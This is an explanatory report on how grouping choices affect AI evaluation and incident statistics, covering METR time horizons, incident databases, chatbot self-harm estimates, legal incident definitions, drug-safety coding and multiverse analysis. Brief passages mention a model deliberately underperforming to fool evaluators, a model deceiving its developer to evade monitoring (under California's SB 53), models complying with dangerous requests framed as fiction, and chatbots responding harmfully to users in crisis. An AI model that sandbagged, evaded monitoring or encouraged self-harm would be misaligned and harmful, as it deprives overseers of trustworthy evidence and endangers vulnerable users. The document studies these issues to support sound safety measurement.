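Mixing tasks of different difficulty can also create a misleading pattern. Some analysts have used METR's data to study an agent's *hazard*, its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task if it has not failed yet. Later analyses found that the hazard falls as the task goes on, which could mean that agents become more reliable as they progress. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that combining easy and hard tasks can produce the same decline.

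Suppose an agent starts 100 long tasks, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each hour, it has a 10% chance of failing any easy task still running and a 50% chance of failing any hard one. In the first hour, it fails 5 easy tasks and 25 hard ones, or 30% of the total. Most of the 70 tasks still running are easy, so the overall failure rate falls to 24% in the second hour and 19% in the third, even though the agent has not become more reliable at either kind of task. The paper argues that horizon curves cannot show whether a falling failure rate comes from the agent becoming more reliable or from hard tasks dropping out, but that repeated runs of the same tasks can.

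### Checkable answers and judgement

Most of METR's evidence comes from tasks that a program can score. Companies can also train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, using the scores as feedback, so progress on them may be unusually fast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may have accelerated less on work whose answers are harder to verify.

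METR's November update includes some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap between the two kinds of task may not last.

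Merging the two kinds of task would make the measured horizon depend heavily on the mix. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours on checkable tasks, with β at 0.6, and always fails judgement tasks. If judgement tasks make up a tenth of the suite at every length, the model's overall success rate falls to 50% at about 19 hours. If they make up a quarter, it falls to 50% at about 8.5 hours. If they make up half, the overall rate is below 50% at every length, so there is no 50% horizon. A reader could not tell from any of these results that the model is excellent at checkable tasks but always fails judgement tasks.

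The merged trend could also mislead. If checkable tasks made up 90% of a suite, a new model could raise the overall success rate from 72% to 81% by improving from 80% to 90% on those tasks, while still failing every judgement task. Separate results would also show when performance on judgement tasks begins to improve, which a merged rate could hide for a long time.

Differences between fields of work can be even larger. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares time horizons across several fields, including self-driving and computer use. It reports that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at interpreting what was on the screen. A single horizon for all these fields would depend more on the evaluator's choice of tasks than on the model's ability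 in any one field.

### Levels, trends and dangerous capability thresholds

A dangerous capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or evaluator considers severe harm possible and expects stronger safeguards. An evaluator who says that a model is below such a threshold today has to rely on the level of the model's time horizon. Suppose a developer has set the threshold at three hours. GPT-5's horizon is below it on METR's original task suite, at 2 hours 18 minutes, and above it on the new one, at 3 hours 34 minutes. Regrouping the tasks by dropping the family weights might change either estimate by up to 10%, which would not move it across the threshold.

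An evaluator can guard against this by requiring a wide margin or by using other evidence. METR used other evidence when it assessed, before GPT-5's release, whether the model posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR also used an AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, partly to check whether the model was deliberately underperforming, and used OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about the reliability of the evidence.

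Even a wide margin may not be enough if the threshold concerns different work from the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons based on METR's chart with data from real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the chart-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam inferred the chart-based estimates from another capability index, but they are far larger than any known effect of regrouping METR's tasks. A threshold for automating AI research therefore needs evidence from research tasks, including ones that call for judgement.

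Forecasts of when a model will cross a threshold rest on both the level and the trend. The time remaining is:

doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

METR's original forecast was that horizons would reach 167 hours, or one month of work, in 2030. Starting from 27 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the formula gives about 9.5 months, which would be September 2027. This assumes that growth continues at the same rate and that a month-long task is enough like the tasks METR has tested. Earlier changes in METR's results give a sense of how far that date could move:

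| Change applied to the November 2026 figures | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Horizon 10% shorter, the largest effect consistent with Barry's test of family weights | About two weeks later |
| Horizon 40% shorter, as for Opus 4.6 on private tasks only | 2.7 months later |
| Horizon shorter by a factor of 2.3, from a systematic error in human times | 4.3 months later |
| Doubling time 26% longer, the difference between the 228-task and 170-task suites | 2.5 months later |

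Regrouping tasks into families barely affects the forecast. Changing the tasks or the human times can move it by several months, but even the largest change in the table puts the date in early 2028, well before 2030. The claim that models may soon reach month-long software tasks is therefore more secure than a prediction of the exact month.

A claim that progress is accelerating, and so that the trend has changed, is less robust than a claim that progress is fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times that rate.

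Even the low end of the range is above one, so the assessment supports some acceleration. Part of the evidence comes from Epoch AI's capability index, which merges many benchmarks into one score, so the estimated size of the acceleration could depend on which benchmarks the index includes and how it combines them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside researchers cannot regroup the data to check.

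## Deciding what counts as one incident

Evaluators can choose their tasks before testing a model, but people who compile an incident database have to draw boundaries around events that have already happened and that journalists have described in different ways. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw these boundaries differently. By mid-2026, the database held 1,460 incidents, while the monitor had 14,530 entries.

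### From news reports to incidents

The AI Incident Database separates *reports* from *incidents*. A report is a source document, such as a news article or court filing, and an incident is the editors' record of an event. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a new article about a known event becomes another report attached to the same incident, as does a later lawsuit, recall or official investigation. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later, the database still has one incident. The copy of the database that Mengesha and colleagues used had 6,787 reports for 1,405 incidents, so counting reports would make the total nearly five times as large.

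An entry must describe a specific event that involved harm or near harm and would probably have turned out differently without an AI system. Near harm means that something outside the system prevented the damage. The event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

Editors can record a later event as a *variant* of a known incident only if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms. They can instead create a new incident if merging the two would hide something important, such as a difference in location or official response.

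A coordinated campaign can have its own record, and so can a single event within it if that event is independently documented and useful to find. Two records in the database can therefore cover the same event. Studies that report a pattern without identifying individual cases belong in a separate collection of "issues".

The OECD's monitor relies on software. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry forms clusters from more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models label each AI-related cluster, and each article in it, as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. If the article labels don't match the cluster's label, the cluster takes the most common article label. To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and a model checks whether any of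 them belong together.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Coverage of a lawsuit filed a year after a death could therefore create a second entry in the monitor, but in the AI Incident Database it would only add a report to the existing entry.

### Why the two totals differ

The monitor's 14,530 entries consist of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Leaving out the hazards reduces the gap between the two sources from tenfold to about sixfold. The comparison is still inexact, because the AI Incident Database counts near harm as an incident.

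The two sources also grow at very different speeds. Volunteers had sent the AI Incident Database 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. The OECD puts the monitor's average at about 10 entries a day in one place and about 30 in another. Even at the lower rate, the monitor adds as many entries in five months as the database has collected in its whole history.

Repeated coverage adds to the difference. When Mengesha and colleagues searched both sources for chatbot-related self-harm in 2024 and 2025, they found 85 matching entries in the monitor and 14 in the database. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, which combine many cases or describe a general pattern, the monitor's 85 entries came down to four individual cases, while the database's 14 included eight. These case counts are not strictly comparable, because the searches used different filters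 and the database's cases include people who had suicidal thoughts but were not injured. Still, the monitor clearly did not contain six times as many cases as the database, as the number of entries would suggest.

Some events have no obvious boundary under any rule. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database lists the whole scandal as one incident, but an editor could have listed the harm to each family separately. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty components came into use, so it is also hard to assign the scandal to a year in a chart of trends.

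Another entry covers a US investigation into more than a dozen fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, while some other Tesla crashes have separate entries. An analyst who counts entries therefore gives one of those separate crashes the same weight as all the fatal crashes in the investigation.

### Counting chatbot-related self-harm

Besides the database entries, Mengesha and colleagues' self-harm study looked at the OECD's entries and estimated how many conversations went wrong:

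| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6-fold rise | Records that editors created |
| Harms described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000-fold rise | The scale of harm mentioned in the sources |
| Entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10-fold rise | The amount of news coverage |
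| Individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | 3-fold rise | Separate cases that reached the news |
| Conversations in which US users sought support | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold rise | Exposure, or the opportunity for harm |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded harmfully | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold rise | The total amount of this kind of harm |
| Harmful conversations as a share of exposure | 60% | 33% | 44% fall | How likely a chatbot was to respond harmfully |

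Two composite reports account for almost all of the very large rise in described harms. One is OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other is an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide. The rise therefore depends on whether anyone published an estimate that year and whether an editor turned it into an entry.

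The rise from two entries in 2024 to 12 in 2025 is weak evidence of a trend. Mengesha and colleagues' own database search procedure rules out reporting a trend if either year has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two. Six of the 2025 entries are safety tests or composite stories, which Atherton and McGregor's current rules would normally exclude from the incident collection.

The database figures cover a few cases that became public, while the conversation estimates are meant to include every harmful response, reported or not. This is why the databases can contain a handful of cases while the estimate is in the millions. It also means the falling failure rate does not contradict the growing number of news stories.

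### What the conversation estimates assume

Mengesha and colleagues first estimated how many Americans use chatbots each week. They combined ChatGPT's worldwide user numbers with the American share of those users (about 18%) and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, which fell from about 75% to 60%. They estimated 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

They then applied OpenAI's estimate, published in October 2025, that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They assumed that this share was the same for every chatbot throughout both years. Based on OpenAI's tests of its own models, they assumed that the share of harmful responses was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

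The estimated fall in harm per exposure comes entirely from this last set of assumptions. An error in the number of users affects harm and exposure equally, so it largely cancels out when one is divided by the other. But OpenAI's tests used challenging conversations, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones, and other companies' chatbots may not have improved at the same rate. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, who are drawn to apps with AI characters. A single figure for all chatbots and ages could hide worsening results among teenagers, and Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing that group separately.

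The annual totals show harm growing by two-thirds, but they also hide a steep rise and fall in the weekly figures. Multiplying the assumed users, conversation share and failure share gives about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024. If the number of users grew steadily during 2025, the weekly figure reached roughly 150,000 in July, then fell to about 29,000 by December, slightly below where it started. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a reversal within a period.

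They classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls. To quantify their confidence, they ran a simulation that assumed each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The result was 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for "escalating", meaning that exposure is not falling and harm per exposure is rising.

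Much of the 31.6% comes from a rule that moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is uncertain. Without that rule, the same inputs would give about 82% for mitigating and 14% for escalating. With or without the rule, a falling failure rate is the best guess but far from certain.

### Fixing the unit with a monitoring question

The four-part question described earlier, which Mengesha and colleagues call a *monitoring question*, makes such choices explicit before anyone searches for data:

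| Part | What it specifies | In the self-harm study |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes the subject to harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it |
| Timeframe | The period for each count | A calendar year |

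A question can be too specific for the available records. Suppose an analyst asks how many teenagers died by suicide with a chatbot's assistance. The search would return few full matches but many partial ones, such as adults who died and teenagers who survived an attempt. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question may be too specific. The analyst could then count all age groups together, or count deaths and attempts together.

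This sign is not conclusive, because their software also counts an entry as a partial match when the language model cannot tell whether it fits, and the model is instructed to choose that answer when in doubt. A large number of partial matches could therefore mean only that news stories often leave out people's ages. In that case, a broader question would produce more matches but would not answer what the analyst wanted to know.

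Narrowing the subject can even reverse a trend. To answer a question about cyberattacks on large financial organisations, Mengesha and colleagues used yearly reports from the telecommunications company Verizon. Confirmed data breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, but breaches at organisations with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50. In both years, most breaches were at organisations of unknown size. The fall may also reflect changes in which organisations contributed data, so the researchers declined to classify the trend.

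The definition of the risk event can matter just as much. In 2025, about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud to the FBI mentioned AI. About 62,000 complaints were about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. An analyst could use either number as a rough count of AI-enabled investment fraud, although the second is about 14 times the first.

Exposure is easier to measure for self-driving cars. Reported crashes of automated vehicles in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. Mengesha and colleagues give this trend a 91% weight for "mitigating", mainly because companies have to report these crashes to a regulator. The count still needs care because two companies may each report the same crash.

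### Causes, harms and overlapping categories

Once researchers have decided what counts as one incident, they sort the incidents into categories. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes taxonomies of causes from taxonomies of harms. One taxonomy of causes records a system's goal, its technical method and the reason it failed, and marks each label as known or only potential. Another records whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether the outcome was intentional, and when it happened. Taxonomies of harms sort incidents by their effects, such as injury, financial loss or violations of rights.

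The same incidents can look different in a table of causes and a table of harms, and both tables can be correct. If a faulty update to one chatbot leads to financial loss, injury and a privacy breach, the incidents fall into one category of cause and three of harm. Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies can usefully coexist because people use them to answer different questions, but that conflicting definitions of an incident cause difficulties because legal duties depend on the definition.

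MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate every incident in the AI Incident Database for 13 types of harm, on a five-level severity scale from negligible to catastrophic. One incident can cause several types of harm, and "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. If an analyst counted every rating as a separate incident, including negligible ones, 1,460 incidents would become 18,980.

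Leaving out the negligible ratings does not solve the problem. Suppose 40 incidents caused physical harm and 50 caused psychological harm, including 25 that caused both. The merged category contains 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 incidents, not 90. An analyst who has only the two totals cannot calculate the size of the merged category.

Counting one incident under several types of harm can also create a false trend. If coders assign an average of 1.2 types of harm to each incident one year and 1.5 the next, the sum of the category totals rises by 25% even if the number of incidents stays the same. MIT added three types of harm (psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation) to an earlier list of ten, so comparing totals from the old and new lists could also show a false increase.

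Different people may also sort the same incident differently. Mengesha and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When people decided whether database entries fully matched a monitoring question, their average kappa was 0.56 for injuries involving self-driving cars and 0.68 for harm involving chatbots. Agreement between the language model and the people was higher, at 0.69 and 0.81 respectively.

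These averages come from only three people for the first question and four for the second, and the researchers treat them as a rough check. They suspect that one case of perfect agreement with the model arose because the person had seen its labels. The averages also concern whether an entry matches, not how many harms it contains, which is what varied most in the self-harm study.

MIT reports that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is reassuring only if experts agree well. Paeth and colleagues found that detailed definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it. A small change in the number of incidents in one category may therefore come from how annotators classified the incidents rather than from a change in how many occurred.

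### Legal definitions of an incident

Lawmakers define incidents in order to decide what companies must report, and their definitions are much narrower than those of the public databases. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act is one that leads to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
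- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other reportable incident. An incident's category therefore determines both whether it counts and when the provider must report it.

Under California's SB 53, a law for developers of the most advanced AI models, a "critical safety incident" covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as deaths or injuries caused by the theft of a model or by loss of control over it. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Such deception counts even if nobody is hurt, whereas the European definition is based mainly on harm that has occurred and leaves out near misses.

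Most of the conversations in the self-harm study would fall outside both definitions. A chatbot's harmful response is not a serious incident under the European definition unless it leads to one of the listed harms, and a single suicide would not normally count as a catastrophic risk under California's. A regulator could therefore record no incidents of this kind in a year with an estimated four million such conversations.

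The legal definitions also don't specify how many incidents to count when one fault recurs. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with how to count harm from one model when that harm is spread across many people or many companies' products. If a hospital system misjudges 500 patients because of one error, the definition determines whether the harm is serious enough to report, but not whether to count one incident or 500.

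Mandatory reporting will not provide a better public count soon. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Mengesha and colleagues write that the reports will go to different authorities, which are not required to combine or publish them. California does not require public disclosure either.

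### Specific and grouped terms in drug safety

Drug regulators have dealt with similar problems for decades. They collect reports of *adverse events*, health problems that occur after someone takes a drug or vaccine, and code them with a medical vocabulary called MedDRA. *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* describes its five levels. Hepatitis B, for example, is a "preferred term" within hepatic viral infections, which belong to a broader group of liver disorders and then to one of the classes organised mainly by organ. The fifth level, below the preferred terms, contains even more specific wordings. *Assessment of safety profile of secukinumab in real-world scenario*, a study of one drug, counts 25,077 preferred terms and 27 classes at the broadest level.

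Analysts search these reports for *signals*, combinations of a drug and an event that appear more often than expected. Suppose they follow up a combination if it has at least three reports and at least twice the expected number. A drug has two reports for each of three similar liver problems, with 0.5 expected by chance for each. None of the three has enough reports to qualify alone, but merged into one category they have six reports against an expected 1.5, which qualifies as a signal.

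Merging can also hide a signal. If a drug has six reports of a rare liver problem where 0.5 would be expected, the problem easily qualifies as a signal. If analysts merge it with common complaints that have 60 reports, also the number expected, the group has 66 reports against an expected 60.5 and no longer stands out.

In *Identifying adverse events of vaccines using a Bayesian method*, Crooks, Prieto-Merino and Evans (2012) tested a form of partial pooling as an alternative to both splitting and merging. In their method, the estimate for one event draws on reports of medically similar events. They used reports of digestive problems in children after 15 common vaccines, coded with an older World Health Organization vocabulary rather than MedDRA.

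A simple analysis of 655 combinations of vaccine and event found 132 signals. Adjusting for age, sex, year and country, where appropriate, reduced the number by a third, to 88. Partial pooling, which shares information between categories, then added four signals and removed three. Crooks and colleagues did not compare partial pooling with merging the terms outright, so their result does not show that the level of the vocabulary is unimportant.

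*How to interact with medical terminologies?*, a study of tools for searching MedDRA, reports from separate tests that merging terms into groups can increase the number of signals but does not necessarily reveal them earlier. The researchers suspected that their groups contained too many terms. Experts have to investigate each signal, so having more of them is useful only if enough are real.

MedDRA's users also choose different levels for different purposes. *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels* explains that preferred terms are useful for coding and analysis but can make the side effects on a product label harder to understand. Companies and regulators therefore group similar terms, but they have no agreed rules for doing so. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* describes how the US Food and Drug Administration created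 its own groupings for reviewing new drugs.

MedDRA's categories also overlap, since one preferred term can belong to several organ classes. MedDRA therefore designates one class as primary for each term, and the secukinumab study used only the primary class in its analysis of organ systems. An incident database could likewise give each incident one primary type of harm for calculating totals and keep the others for searches.

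Analysts can study drug safety data at several levels of detail because the databases store specific terms and group them afterwards. They can do the same with an incident database only if its editors record events separately. If a single entry covers a dozen crashes, an analyst who wants to separate them by location or cause has to go back to the original sources, which may not contain the details.

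## Testing whether a conclusion depends on granularity

Anyone who has the result for each prompt, task or event can regroup the results and check whether a conclusion still holds. The recalculation is quick, but deciding which groupings to try takes more thought. An analyst who decides after seeing the results can easily favour groupings that support the answer they hoped for.

### A procedure in five steps

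1. State the decision and the figure it rests on.
2. List the defensible partitions before seeing the results, with a reason for each.
3. Recompute the figure under every partition on the list, keeping the items and judgements the same.
4. Record whether the decision changes, not only how far the number moves.
5. If the decision changes, choose the partition that fits the purpose. If the purpose does not favour one, report the result under each.

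Take models A and B from the earlier example, in which A failed on 2% of fraud prompts and 20% of weapons prompts, and B on 5% of each. A company plans to choose the model with the lower category average. Its testers can defend treating fraud as one, three or nine categories and weapons as one or three, which makes six partitions. If the kinds of fraud all have the same failure rate, and so do the kinds of weapon, A's average is:

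| | Fraud as 1 category | Fraud as 3 | Fraud as 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons as 1 category | 11% | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| Weapons as 3 | 15.5% | 11% | 6.5% |

B's average is always 5%, so the company would choose A under one partition and B under the other five. With m kinds of fraud and w kinds of weapon, A's average is (2m + 20w) / (m + w) per cent, which is below 5% only when m is more than five times w.

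A different decision might not depend on the partition. If the company rejected any model with a category average above 3%, it would reject A under all six partitions, even though A's average varies fourfold.

The five partitions that favour B do not give it a five-in-six chance of being the better choice, because the testers could change the count by listing more ways to divide fraud. The company has to choose based on its purpose. If it wants the fewest failures in use, A is better when fraud makes up more than five-sixths of the harmful requests it expects. Even then, B may be better if a weapons failure does far more damage than a fraud failure.

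For the second step, *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to this kind of analysis, distinguishes defensible options from equivalent ones. An option is defensible if it would be acceptable as the only analysis in a paper. Two defensible options are equivalent if they are interchangeable by some stated criterion, such as measuring the same thing. Grouping prompts by topic and grouping them by attack technique are both defensible, but they answer different questions, so a disagreement between them does not make either result fragile. Short and colleagues advise researchers to preregister the list by publishing it before the analysis.

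The fourth step matters because a result can keep its direction but lose statistical significance. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) ran 1,755 alternative analyses of a set of published papers. For one paper, 95% of the alternatives gave an effect in the published direction, but only 3% gave one that was also statistically significant.

### Multiverse analysis

The procedure is a form of *multiverse analysis*, in which researchers repeat an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and examine all the results. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman) traces the name to a 2016 paper by Steegen and colleagues. That paper re-examined a claim that fertility affects women's religiosity and politics differently depending on whether they are single.

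Several of the choices were about how to categorize the women. The original study had sorted them into high and low fertility by menstrual cycle day, and related papers had drawn the boundaries in four other ways. An analyst could also reasonably count women who said they were dating or involved with one partner as single or as in a relationship, or leave them out.

The original study reported a significant effect on religiosity in two samples, but the effect was significant under 7 of 120 reasonable combinations of choices in the first sample and 88 of 210 in the second. For social attitudes, the result depended heavily on how the analysis classified the women who gave the ambiguous answer. Counting them as single nearly always produced a significant effect, and counting them as being in a relationship removed it. Both classifications had two groups, so the difference came from moving the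 boundary between the groups, not from using finer categories.

### Specification curves

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) introduces a way to display and test such a set of results. The method sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks under each one the choices that produced it, so readers can see which choices go with high or low results. For models A and B, the curve would show the difference between their averages under each partition, ranging from A being 1.2 percentage points better to A being 10.5 points worse. A would be better under only one partition.

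The main example in "Specification Curve Analysis" is a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The paper identifies 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data. The estimates were in the predicted direction in 1,704 of them, but statistically significant in only 37.

To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and repeated all 1,728 analyses each time. Shuffling breaks any real link between names and deaths, yet 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets gave at least 37 significant results. Even the near-unanimous direction of the results was weak evidence (p = 0.156), because the analyses all use the same storms and so tend to agree whether or not there is a real effect.

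In a second example, the claim held up. Job applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer calls from employers in all 90 analyses, and the difference was significant in 85. Fewer than 1 in 500 shuffles would be expected to match that.

### Shuffling items between categories

Shuffling can also show whether failure rates differ between categories by more than chance. The tester first measures how much the rates vary, for example by their standard deviation. A program then assigns the prompts to categories at random, keeping each category the same size, and measures the variation again. After a few thousand repetitions, the tester can see how often the rates vary as much between random categories as between the real ones.

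Suppose a model fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts, which the testers have divided into ten categories of 100. The categories have 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2 failures. The worst category has four times the failure rate of the best, but if the testers shuffled the prompts among the categories at random, about 70% of shuffles would produce at least as much variation. The difference is therefore no reason to treat the worst category as a weak point. If the categories instead had 14, 9, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 failures, only about one shuffle in a thousand would produce as much variation, and merging the categories would probably hide a real difference.

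Even if the test finds no more variation than chance would produce, the categories' true failure rates may still differ, especially if each category has few examples. The result also applies only to the set of categories tested. A model may fail equally often on every topic but much more often in long conversations. If the test includes several wordings of one request, the program should keep them together when it shuffles, because shuffling them separately makes chance variation look too small.

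### Correcting for many comparisons

In the earlier example with 50 categories of 20 prompts, a tester who flagged every category with two or more failures had a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. For an overall risk of 5%, the limit for each of the 50 categories is 0.1%. The tester then flags a category only if it has at least four failures in 20, and the chance of any false alarm falls to about 3%.

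The correction also makes real weaknesses harder to find. A category with a true failure rate of 10% would show two or more failures in 61% of tests, but four or more in only 13%. Less strict corrections limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged categories instead of trying to prevent every one. They suit a first round of testing, when a false alarm only means writing some new prompts.

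A tester who looks for the worst category under ten partitions and reports only one of those partitions has made far more comparisons than the report shows. Short and colleagues note that correcting for unreported analyses requires a list of every analysis researchers could defensibly have run. The correction also doesn't show which choices the result depends on, so it can't replace recomputing the result.

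### Partial pooling

In a simple version of partial pooling, the tester adds some imaginary trials to every category, at the failure rate typical of the whole set. These imaginary results are called the *prior*:

estimated rate = (failures + prior failures) / (trials + prior trials)

With a prior of 2 failures in 100 trials, the estimates for two categories that both show a 10% failure rate come out quite differently:

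| Observed | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 failures in 20 trials | (2 + 2) / (20 + 100) | 3.3% |
| 20 failures in 200 trials | (20 + 2) / (200 + 100) | 7.3% |

The estimate for the smaller category moves most of the way towards 2%, because two failures in 20 trials could easily be chance. The estimate for the larger category stays close to its own failure rate. Fine categories are therefore less risky to use, since a category with few trials gets an estimate close to the rate for the whole set.

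The strength of the prior, here 100 trials, should be estimated from how much failure rates vary across the categories. The less they vary beyond what chance would produce, the stronger the prior should be. Suppose a test has many categories of 200 trials each, with an average failure rate of 2%. Chance alone would give the measured rates a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. An observed standard deviation of 1.7 points implies a prior worth about 100 trials, while 3 points implies one worth about 23. The weaker prior raises the estimate for 2 failures in 20 from 3.3% to 5.7%. With only a handful of categories, the variation can't be measured well, so it makes sense to try several strengths.

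Pooling categories, which shrinks their estimates towards the average, can hide a rare but severe weakness. Suppose the category with 2 failures in 20 is biological weapons, and the company's limit is 5%. Pooling lowers the estimated failure rate from 10%, which is over the limit, to 3.3%, which is under it. It also narrows the 95% interval from 1–32% to 1–7%. The extra precision comes from assuming that the model handles biological weapons much as it handles everything else, which the test should be checking. For harms this severe, testers should look at the unpooled results, read each failure, and pool the category only with others they have good reason to think are similar.

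### When to stop splitting

Suppose a tester wants to know how likely a model is to comply with a Spanish prompt that asks about poisons and claims to be for a novel. The model has complied with 4% of prompts about poisons, 7% of those in Spanish and 12% of those presented as fiction. Each rate is correct for its own class, but this prompt belongs to all three. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such classes the *reference class problem*.

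Combining the three descriptions gives a narrower category, but it may contain only a few prompts. With enough added detail, the prompt ends up in a category by itself. If the model has answered it only once, the failure rate can only be 0% or 100%, which isn't meaningful. Running the same prompt 100 times would give a rate for that exact wording but would show little about how the model handles other requests.

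A common rule for choosing a category is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but several classes may be equally narrow. Testers can also ask whether a split would separate failures that differ in cause, safeguards or severity, and whether it would leave enough data. Each of these rules works badly in some cases.

One reason to split categories by cause is that failures with the same cause often need the same repair. Yu and colleagues report that Ghosh and colleagues found distinct clusters among prompts labelled as violent wrongdoing, such as planning an operation and role-playing a story. But if a model answers any dangerous question once the user calls it fiction, its failures on weapons, fraud and self-harm share a cause, so this rule would put them in one category. Testers would also discover the cause only after finding and studying the failures, which is too late to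 plan the test around it.

The safeguard rule works well for a company with separate filters for weapons and self-harm. But if a company relies on the same refusal training for everything, the rule gives no reason to separate nerve gas from insults. A model that refused a thousand requests for insults and complied with five about nerve gas would then have a failure rate of only 0.5%.

A severity rule would separate those two, but severity often depends on the response. If a user asks how to grow a bacterium, one answer might be a textbook summary and another a working protocol for a dangerous strain. Testers can sort the responses by severity afterwards, but to calculate a rate of severe failures, they have to divide by the number of prompts that could have led to one, and they cannot always identify those prompts beforehand. The severity levels also need justifying. Of the 210 benchmarks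 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for them.

The data rule is to stop when another split would leave too few trials for the claim. A claim that the failure rate is below 5% needs 59 independent trials without a failure. Suppose experts can write only 20 genuinely different prompts about nerve gas. Following the rule would mean merging them with prompts about pistols, although a good record on pistols is little evidence about nerve gas. It would be better to keep nerve gas as a separate category and report 20 trials, no failures and an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate.

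Differences in severity or safeguards are therefore good reasons to keep categories separate, even when data are scarce. The amount of data should determine how strong a claim the tester makes about each category. Causes are most useful for regrouping failures after the test. If none of the four rules supports a split, the tester can usually merge the categories.

### Objections to trying several partitions

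Even 20 prompts can be partitioned in about 52 trillion ways, far too many to test. Almost all of these partitions are senseless, and including poor options makes the analysis worse. Del Giudice and Gangestad consider an analyst who treats five two-way choices as arbitrary when one option is better in each. Only one of the 32 combinations, or 3%, is then fully justified. With three options for each choice, the share falls to 0.4%, and the well-justified results may be hard to find among the others.

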